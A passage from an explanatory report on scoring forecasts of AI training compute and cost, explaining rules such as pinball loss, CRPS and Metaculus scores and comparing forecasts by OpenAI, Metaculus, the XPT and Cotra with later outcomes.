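|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 8.4 × 10^25 | 25.93 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Median | 5.2 × 10^26 | 26.72 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 75th | 3.8 × 10^27 | 27.58 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
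| Total | | | | | 0.42 |

The median was almost exactly right, so nearly all of the loss comes from the width of the range. If the record in January 2027 is still GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP, the total loss rises to 0.55.

A forecaster who had given quartiles of 3, 5 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP would have lost 0.11, because that range is equally well centered and about a quarter as wide on a logarithmic scale. One who had given 3, 5 and 8 × 10^25 would have lost 1.40, because that range, though just as narrow, is ten times too low. A forecaster with a perfect median would lose that much only if the upper and lower quartiles were 5.6 orders of magnitude apart, a ratio of about 400,000.

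These totals depend heavily on luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who believed the Metaculus range should have expected to lose about 1.27, three times the actual loss. Peter Muehlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, illustrates this with two dice. A perfect forecast gives each possible sum its true probability, but a forecast that treats all 11 sums as equally likely scores better one time in three.

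### Intervals and full distributions

The interval score applies to a lower and an upper percentile together. For a central interval from *l* to *u* that should miss the outcome with probability α,

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

The first term penalizes width and the second penalizes a miss. For a pair of quartiles, α is 0.5, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 4 to the score. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1 and each unit adds 20, because outcomes should rarely fall outside it. Apart from a constant factor, the interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, so it doesn't depend on the median.

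*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a weighted interval score that combines the median and as many intervals as the forecaster provides. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked its teams for a median and 11 intervals. The score splits into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low, so a team can see which added most to its score. For a median and two quartiles, the score equals two-thirds of the summed pinball loss, or 0.28 for the Metaculus range.

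With more and more evenly spaced percentiles, the weighted score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the entire distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *x*, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where the bracketed term is 1 if *x* is at or above the outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. For every possible threshold *x*, the formula takes the forecast probability that the record will be no larger than *x*, compares it with what happened, and squares the difference. The CRPS therefore adds up the scores for infinitely many threshold questions. It penalizes probability according to how far it lies from the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it is simply the distance between forecast and outcome.

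The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only one point of the distribution:

log score = ln *f*(*y*),

where *f*(*y*) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. Higher is better. It penalizes a forecaster for having thought the actual outcome improbable, with no limit on the penalty. A forecaster who gave the outcome no chance at all scores minus infinity.

The table applies all four rules to the three forecasts, in orders of magnitude. The last two columns assume a bell curve through the quartiles.

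| Forecast | Pinball loss | Interval score | CRPS | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus range | 0.42 | 1.66 | 0.29 | −1.13 |
| 3, 5 and 8 × 10^26 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 3, 5 and 8 × 10^25 | 1.40 | 3.61 | 0.82 | −4.78 |

Bracher and colleagues point out that percentiles alone don't determine the log score. For the last forecast, the outcome is far in the tail, where the shape of the curve is a guess. Replacing the bell curve with a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom and the same quartiles would raise the log score from −4.78 to −3.06. Calculating the pinball loss requires no such guess, but forecasters with the same quartiles get the same loss even if their tails are very different.

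### Distance or probability

The four rules rank these forecasts in the same order, but they can disagree. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means. The log score is better for the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider curve made 190 slightly less improbable. The weighted interval score is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its percentiles are closer to 190.

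If the count is hospital beds, the second forecast was more useful. A hospital that prepared for that forecast's 95th percentile would have had 128 beds instead of 118. A company planning power supplies for training runs would likewise be better off with a forecast that is slightly too low than with one that is much too low. A regulator who wants to know whether forecasters took an extreme run seriously has more reason to look at the log score.

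The rules also differ in how strongly they discourage overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes the Metaculus range but reports one a quarter as wide around the same median. With a bell curve, the expected pinball loss rises by only 8 percent, from 1.27 to 1.38, while the expected CRPS rises by 20 percent, from 0.69 to 0.83. The expected log score falls by 5.7, so the reported curve is typically about 300 times lower at the outcome than the curve the forecaster believes. Under all three rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the range they believe, but under the pinball loss a forecaster could be badly overconfident for a long time before the scores made it obvious.

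Metaculus saw this difference when it reviewed its AI questions. Its two ways of pooling forecasts scored similarly on CRPS, but the one that makes pooled forecasts more extreme did clearly worse on the log score, mainly because the forecasts were already overconfident.

An unlimited penalty also lets one terrible forecast outweigh dozens of good ones. Organizers of US influenza forecasting contests addressed this by cutting off the log score at −10. According to Bracher and colleagues, the cutoff made the score improper, because a forecaster whose score is already −10 loses nothing by being even more wrong.

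### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus chose the log score because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences. It avoids infinite penalties by adding a flat 0.01 to the height of every forecaster's curve. Users see two scores derived from the log score.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly over the question's range. Metaculus gives the formula for a numerical question as

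Baseline score = 100 × (ln *f*(*y*) − ln *b*) ÷ 2,

with the range rescaled to a length of 1. The constant *b* is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open, and 0.9 if both are. Zero means no better than the flat forecast. In November 2023 the median score on numerical questions was +14, and the possible scores ran from −230 to +183.

The flat forecast used as the baseline depends on the limits the question's writer chose. Suppose a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^26 and 10^31 FLOP, and the outcome falls inside that range. If both ends of the question are open, this vague forecast scores +86 when the limits are 10^25 and 10^50, but +14 when they are 10^25 and 10^31. Baseline scores from questions with different limits are therefore not comparable.

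The Peer score compares forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. For numerical questions, the published limits of ±408 imply that Metaculus halves the result, as it does for the Baseline score. All participants' scores add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. A positive score means only that a forecaster did better than the others did on average, and the others may all have forecast poorly.

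Metaculus gave the Community Prediction a Baseline score of 26.7 and a Peer score of 24.5 for the January 2022 compute date. These scores imply that, at the outcome, its curve was typically about 1.7 times as high as the flat forecast's and 1.6 times as high as the average participant's.

Both scores are averaged over the time a question is open, so an outdated range keeps counting toward the score until the forecaster updates it. If a question settles early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. This matters for threshold questions. For example, a question about whether a run will exceed 10^28 FLOP before 2029 can settle early only if the answer is yes. Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by starting close to 100 percent and lowering their forecasts later.

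Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20 percent chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5 percent chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24 percent this week and 5 percent afterward. If Metaculus ignored the time after an early settlement, this forecast would score +36 on average, while one that started at 99 percent would score +68. Metaculus instead scores that time as zero, so the honest forecast averages +56 and the one that started at 99 percent averages +48.

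### Raw FLOP or orders of magnitude

All the losses above use logarithms. Scoring the same forecasts in raw FLOP reverses part of the ranking.

| Forecast | Pinball loss, orders of magnitude | Pinball loss, raw FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 8 × 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Metaculus range | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10^26 |
| 3, 5 and 8 × 10^25 | 1.40 | 6.6 × 10^26 |

In raw FLOP, the forecast that was ten times too low scores better than the Metaculus forecast, whose median was almost perfect. Almost nine-tenths of the Metaculus forecast's loss comes from its upper quartile, which is 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP above the outcome. A forecast can be too low by at most the outcome itself, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it can be too high by any amount.

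Gneiting and Raftery proved that the pinball loss stays proper if the scorer first applies any function that never decreases, such as the logarithm, to the forecast and the outcome. The 75th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 75th percentile, so an honest forecaster gives the same answer whether or not the scorer takes logarithms. The choice of scale only determines which errors are penalized most.

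Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for using a logarithmic scale when the quantity grows exponentially, as epidemics do in their early stages. Suppose two forecasters predict training compute five years ahead, and one's yearly growth factor is too low by a factor of 1.25 while the other's is too high by the same factor. Both forecasts miss by a factor of about 3, but in raw units the low forecast's error is only a third of the high one's. Raw scores would therefore favor forecasters who underestimate growth. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal, and dividing them by the number of years gives the error in yearly growth.

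Scoring in raw units also distorts averages over several dates. If the record grows fivefold a year, missing it by the same factor five years later adds a penalty about 3,000 times as large, so the last date decides the result. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub with logarithms, the ranking of the models changed. The penalty grew for missing the start of a wave and shrank for missing the decline after a peak.

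Orders of magnitude are a better unit than raw FLOP for judging forecasts of the record run. Raw FLOP could still suit a user whose losses are proportional to the error in FLOP, such as a supplier left with unsold chips.

The log score avoids the choice. Changing from raw FLOP to base-10 logarithms multiplies the height of everyone's curve at the outcome by *y* × ln 10, so

log score in orders of magnitude = log score in raw FLOP + ln(*y* × ln 10).

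The added term depends only on the outcome. For an outcome of 5 × 10^26 FLOP it is about 62.3, so the raw log scores of the three forecasts are all 62.3 lower, and the gaps between them are unchanged. The Peer score is made up of these gaps, so it doesn't depend on the scale. The Baseline score does depend on the scale, because a forecast that is flat in raw FLOP puts nearly all its probability on the highest order of magnitude.

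### Several dates of one record

A question with four dates looks like four tests of a forecaster, but the dates share most of their history. A surprisingly large run in 2025 raises the record in 2026 and probably in 2030 too. If the record is a random walk with a known growth rate, and someone forecasts it for horizons *h* and *k* on the same day, with *h* the shorter, the correlation between the two errors is

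√(*h*/*k*).

The correlation between the errors of five-year and ten-year forecasts is 0.71. With forecasts for one, two, five and ten years ahead, roughly the horizons of the four Metaculus dates in January 2021, the average error is about as good a test of whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low as 1.5 independent errors would be. Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the correlation between errors further.

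Forecasts made at different times are better evidence. In the same random walk, a forecast made in January 2021 for January 2022 and one made in January 2022 for January 2023 have independent errors, because each error depends only on growth during the year forecast. Five such yearly forecasts would provide five tests, but only of skill at forecasting one year ahead.

Statisticians have no standard way to handle overlapping dates. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for whether one forecaster is really better than another has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for several horizons. They suggest either scoring the dates together as a single path or looking at each horizon separately, since long-range errors vary more and can dominate an average. Metaculus sometimes gives less weight to closely related questions in a tournament, especially those in one group. It divides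 prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and considers this rule essentially proper only if the tournament has enough independent questions.

### Errors in the outcome

The outcome of a compute question is usually an outsider's estimate, and an error in that estimate can change a forecast's score. Even when Epoch is "confident" about a model's compute, its error band is a factor of 3 in either direction. The next table shows two forecasts rescored at each end of that band.

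| True compute | Metaculus range | 3, 5 and 8 × 10^26 | Lead of the narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The narrow forecast still scores better, but it loses most of its advantage. The forecast centered on 5 × 10^25 would have a loss of 2.12 at the top of the band but only 0.69 at the bottom, not much more than the other two. A true value of 1.7 × 10^26 is about a third of the center of one narrow forecast and about three times the center of the other, so the two would score almost the same.

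A proper score also rewards people for predicting the number that will settle the question. If that number is Epoch's estimate, forecasters should predict the estimate and allow for its errors, which can make an honest range wider than it would be for the true compute.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

A forecast for 2050 cannot be compared with the outcome until 2050. To reward careful thought about such questions within months, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts instead.

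In the basic form of reciprocal scoring, the organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organizers score that prediction with an ordinary proper scoring rule. If people expect the other group to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer themselves. The method can produce scores within days.

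The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards predicting other people's opinions. Suppose a participant agreed with Cotra that the largest training run of 2050 would cost $510 billion, but expected the other group's median to be the superforecasters' $300 million. The participant would expect a pinball loss of 1.6 for the median alone from entering $510 billion, and no loss from entering $300 million. Participants with unusual information can therefore expect a worse score if they use it, unless they think the others have it too. If both groups share a mistake, such as relying on an outdated price table, everyone can score well with wrong forecasts.

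Asking people separately for their own beliefs and their predictions of others' beliefs reduces the damage, because unusual beliefs stay on record. XPT participants gave both. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that those most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. That error isn't evidence about whether their own forecasts were too high.

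Waiting for the short-range questions to settle may not resolve such disagreements either. Karger and colleagues found that participants who gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts did not do so for the short range. Two people can therefore earn similar scores for 2024 and 2030 even if their 2050 forecasts differ by orders of magnitude.

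## How past forecasts compared with what happened

The target dates of several forecasts of the record run have now passed. The table also includes a few single-number forecasts from before 2021, when percentile forecasts of the record were rare. The percentiles in the last column are based on half of a bell curve on each side of the median, on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all the outcomes are outsiders' estimates.

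| Forecast | Made | Target date | Forecast value or percentiles | Outcome | Where the outcome fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, continued | 2018 | Mid-2023 | 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | About 1,200 times lower |
| Metaculus, chance of a 6 × 10^23 FLOP run | Early 2019 | End of 2019 | 70% | No such run | |
| One Metaculus user | 2019 | July 2020 | Above 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 | Over 50 times lower |
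| Metaculus, compute | 2021 | January 2022 | 6.7 × 10^23, 1.5 × 10^24, 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 | 42nd percentile |
| Metaculus, compute | By early 2023 | February 2023 | 2.3 × 10^24, 4.9 × 10^24, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^24 | 30th percentile |
| Metaculus, compute | By January 2025 | January 2026 (assumed) | 8.4 × 10^25, 5.2 × 10^26, 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 49th percentile |
| Metaculus, cost | About 2023 | 2023 | $60, $128, $214 million | $178 million | 67th percentile |
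| XPT superforecasters, cost | 2022 | End of 2024 | $10, $35, $70 million (5th, 50th, 95th) | About $178 million (disputable) | Above the 95th percentile |
| XPT experts, cost | 2022 | End of 2024 | $60 million (median) | About $178 million (disputable) | 3 times the median |
| Cotra, cost | 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | Half the forecast |
| Cotra, compute | 2020 | 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 times the forecast |

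Forecasts from 2018 and 2019 were far too high, while the XPT's cost forecasts from 2022 were probably too low. In all four Metaculus forecasts with quartiles, the outcome fell between the quartiles. Well-calibrated forecasts would average two out of four, but four related outcomes are too few to show that the ranges were too wide.

### Extending the 2018 trend

After OpenAI published its 2018 compute trend, its co-founder Greg Brockman told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Carey (2018) called that a bold prediction in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years multiplies compute about 145,000-fold. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2023. The largest known run at that time was GPT-4's, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

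Carey wanted to know how long anyone could afford the trend:

1. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs.
3. A large technology company might spend $20 billion on one run, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
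4. The US government might spend 1 percent of national output, or $200 billion. The trend would get there in five to six years.
5. New hardware that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years.

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years and warned that it could stop sooner, which it did almost immediately. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. To stay on the trend, a run would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute.

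Carey's upper limit was therefore correct, but it was of little use for forecasting the next record. The trend also did not end for the reason Carey analyzed. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million, about as much as AlphaGo Zero, so developers had stopped scaling long before they reached any of these budget limits.

Others repeated the warning about affordability. An AI Impacts essay cited Carey for the view that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, wrote that the growth rate OpenAI had measured could not last long, but it had already ended by then. The record training run in January 2022 used about seven times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas growth at OpenAI's rate would have produced one using about 30,000 times as much.

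Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported similar warnings from experts about the slower growth that followed. Companies have so far kept paying. Using Epoch's data to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, about doubling each year. Nobody can score a warning that costs will "soon" be too high, because it gives no date or probability.

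Forecasters on Metaculus also expected fast growth at first. The Metaculus question *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) asked whether a training run would reach 6 × 10^23 operations before the end of 2019. That was less than four times AlphaGo Zero's compute, and at OpenAI's rate the record would have grown that much in seven months. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70 percent chance, but it didn't happen. GPT-3, released the following year, used only half that much.

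The forecasters may also have started from a mistaken figure, since AlphaStar had already passed that level according to the 2019 workshop's estimate, though not according to Cotra's.

### The early Metaculus dates

Metaculus has displayed two different results, 13,500 and 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days, beside its forecast for January 2022. The lower one must be right, because Metaculus settled a later date at 31,700 and the record for the largest training run can't fall. The higher result, equal to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, also exceeds Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months after the forecast date.

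The forecast's Baseline score of +26.7 supports the same conclusion. A bell curve with the same quartiles is 23 times lower at 321,000 than at 13,500, so it would have produced a strongly negative score.

The 31,700 figure most likely belongs to February 2023. If so, both early outcomes were between the lower quartile and the median, at 80 and 55 percent of the median. The 321,000 figure has no row in the table because its date is unclear and it may be an error.

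The February 2023 result also depends on whether unpublished runs count. The question was about the most compute "ever used", and OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, though it didn't announce the model until March 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaFLOP/s-days, which is twice the forecast's upper quartile and around its 91st percentile. The forecast was therefore much too low if GPT-4 counts, although it was too high for the runs published by then. If Metaculus's figure of 321,000 was for this date, the outcome was at about the 95th percentile.

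Forecasts for 2023 did better on the cost question by will_aldred and Lawrence. The outcome, $178 million, fell between the median and the upper quartile, and the pooled forecast earned a Peer score of 65.4, well above the average participant's.

### The XPT's cost range for 2024

The superforecasters' 90 percent interval for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $10 million to $70 million. Whether the actual cost fell within that range depends on how we measure it.

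Metaculus settled on $178 million for 2023, which is also a reasonable figure for the record training cost through 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* (2025) reports lower Stanford University estimates for models of that period, including $170 million for Meta's flagship and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2.

Epoch's figures are much lower. Its *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* puts the cost of Grok 4 at about $490 million, more than nine times that of Meta's Llama 3, which implies that Llama 3 cost at most $54 million. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Multiplying chip-hours by the cloud rental price gives costs about twice as high, on average, as charging the run for its electricity and its share of the hardware's purchase price.

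Unreleased models could raise the figure instead, because Question 46 of the XPT covered them. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. It would count if OpenAI had done most of that training by the end of 2024.

In orders of magnitude, the interval is log10(70/10) = 0.85 wide. An outcome of $178 million falls outside it by log10(178/70) = 0.41, so

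interval score = 0.85 + 20 × 0.41 ≈ 9.0.

| Record cost by the end of 2024 | Basis | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $54 million | Llama 3, Epoch's method | 0.85 |
| $178 million | Metaculus outcome for 2023 | 9.0 |
| $400 million | GPT-4.5, if it counts | 16 |

Forecasters who believed their range would expect a score of about 1.1 with a bell curve of this width. A moderately wider range, from $5 million to $250 million, would have scored 1.7 for the middle outcome and avoided most of the penalty.

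The superforecasters' forecast for 2030 is already too low by either method. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, nearly twice their 95th percentile of $250 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2030, and that record can't fall before then. The estimate is also above their median of $300 million for 2050. Hadshar noted in 2023 that the XPT's cost forecasts already looked inaccurate, even though participants made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

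Extending the long-run trend would have given a more accurate forecast. Several XPT teams took $10 million as the current cost, and growth from there at the historical rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year would have reached nearly $120 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar documents that one team cited Carey's argument against the 2018 trend. That argument did not rule out slower growth.

### Did Cotra's errors cancel?

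Cotra's 2020 forecast of compute for 2025 was remarkably close, but her forecasts of its two factors were not.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Grok 4 | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | $490 million | 0.49 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.6 |
| Compute | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.25 |

On a logarithmic scale, the errors were −0.31 for spending and +0.41 for price, so they nearly cancel. The price error came from expecting too little progress in chips. Her forecast started at 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and implied an improvement of only 22 percent a year through 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) finds that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance has fallen 30 percent a year. At that rate, her starting figure would reach 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar after five years, close to what xAI seems to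 have achieved.

Some of the cancellation occurs because the table calculates FLOP per dollar by dividing Grok 4's compute by its estimated cost. An error in the cost estimate therefore changes spending and FLOP per dollar in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, so the estimated cost is about $2 per chip-hour. If xAI's true cost was $4 per chip-hour, Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were both almost exactly right.

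Errors in forecasts of chip prices and spending may also offset each other for an economic reason. A company that wants a model of a certain size needs less money if chips are cheaper, so a forecaster who overestimates chip prices will tend to overestimate spending too. If companies instead spend a fixed budget, an error in the price forecast carries over fully into the compute forecast. We can't tell from one run which case is more common.

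The 2022 revision to Cotra's price estimate suggests that her forecast succeeded partly by luck. The original estimate was 2.6 times too low by this measure, and the revised estimate of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar was 3.7 times too high. With $1 billion of spending, the revised estimate implies 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost eight times Grok 4's compute.

The accuracy of Cotra's forecast also depends on what "by 2025" means. If it means the start of 2025, Grok 4 doesn't count, because it came out that July. The largest published figure at that point was Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the forecast was eight times too high.

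### The XPT's 38 resolved questions

A handful of compute forecasts can't show much about forecasting skill. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored a larger set of forecasts, on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had outcomes by the middle of that year. Those 38 questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant.

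Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move a participant from the middle of the group into the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

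These rules succeeded partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Training compute changes quickly, and forecasters have disagreed about which trend to extend. In early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues offered two trends, one doubling every six months and one, for the largest models, doubling every ten. Extending the January 2022 record at the six-month rate gives about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for mid-2025, a third of Grok 4's compute. The ten-month rate gives 2 × 10^25, which is 23 times too low.

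The institute's summary gives no result for question 46, so it isn't clear whether compute spending is among the 38. Morris, writing with the institute, called question 46 an "early warning" indicator of AI risk and proposed asking participants to revise their long-range forecasts once they knew the 2024 outcome. The disagreement about cost would make that difficult, because the $54 million estimate is below the experts' median and the $178 million estimate is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

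Forecasts of AI benchmark results erred in a clear direction. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

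Both groups made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

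### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved questions about AI. The 64 yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the 88 numerical questions had 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. Metaculus scored the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the numerical forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better for both.

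| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question and a flat distribution over the allowed range for a numerical one. The Community Prediction beat it by 17 percent on yes-or-no questions and 44 percent on numerical ones. When Metaculus repeatedly resampled the numerical results, chance explained such a lead less than 0.1 percent of the time. However, a flat distribution is easy to beat, particularly if the allowed range is much wider than the range of plausible outcomes. Metaculus did not compare its forecasters with a trend line, which XPT participants failed to beat.

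The study measured accuracy but did not test whether forecasts were too high or too low. A researcher at Open Philanthropy tested for this bias in the AI progress tournament, which included the first two dates of the compute question. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear outcomes. Across those questions, the outcomes were spread evenly over the forecasters' percentiles, as they should be if there is no bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the combined results.

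The compute result agrees with the two early dates, which both came in below the median. It is limited evidence about training runs, because some of the compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. When forecasts in the tournament were too high, they tended to miss badly, with the outcome below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

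About 70 percent of the tournament's forecasts scored better than a flat distribution when their questions closed. Their average log score was 0.70, below the 2.17 average for all numerical questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Muehlbacher objected that comparing scores at closing is unfair because many of the tournament's questions, unlike most on Metaculus, closed more than a year before their outcomes.

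Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in a separate series of contests. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of test scores from several groups. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and the MATH result fell far into the upper tail of their distributions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still forecast too low.

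### Why some forecasts were too low

One explanation is that people distrust exponential growth. After seeing a quantity triple every year, they may doubt the next few triplings and expect growth to level off. The XPT superforecasters' medians imply that spending would grow only 19 percent a year between 2024 and 2030, after roughly tripling every year for more than a decade.

But forecasters have sometimes overestimated growth. In 2019, Metaculus forecasters gave a 70 percent chance to a run that did not happen, and the user who expected a record above 200,000 petaFLOP/s-days by July 2020 relied too heavily on the exponential trend. XPT participants also expected carbon removal to grow far faster than it did.

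Forecasters seem to have relied too much on the few years before each forecast. In 2018 and 2019 they had just seen compute double every few months and forecast too high, while in 2022 they had seen several years of roughly flat published costs and forecast too low. This explanation fits the compute forecasts better than a general distrust of growth does, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters kept underestimating progress on benchmarks after a year of surprises.

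Conformity within groups is another possible cause. Some readers of the XPT results suspected that superforecasters defer to one another, and the experts did lower their initially much higher spending forecasts during the tournament. If the correct outcome is $178 million or more, lowering those forecasts probably made the experts less accurate.

Conformity can't explain why the superforecasters started with low forecasts. Participants also didn't always converge. Morris reports that they disagreed about the chance of human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. On question 46, the main sign of conformity is the experts' large revision, but persuasion could also explain it.

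There is also good reason to doubt that the forecasters have a lasting bias. The four AI results in the XPT all came from rapid progress in language models, and the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would give a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the joint probability would be 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

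The truth is between these extremes. Even if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters gave the combined result only a small chance, which is some evidence that they were too pessimistic about AI. A single unexpected boom is enough to explain the experts' misses. The cost forecasts add little independent evidence, because the same boom that improved the models also paid for larger training runs.
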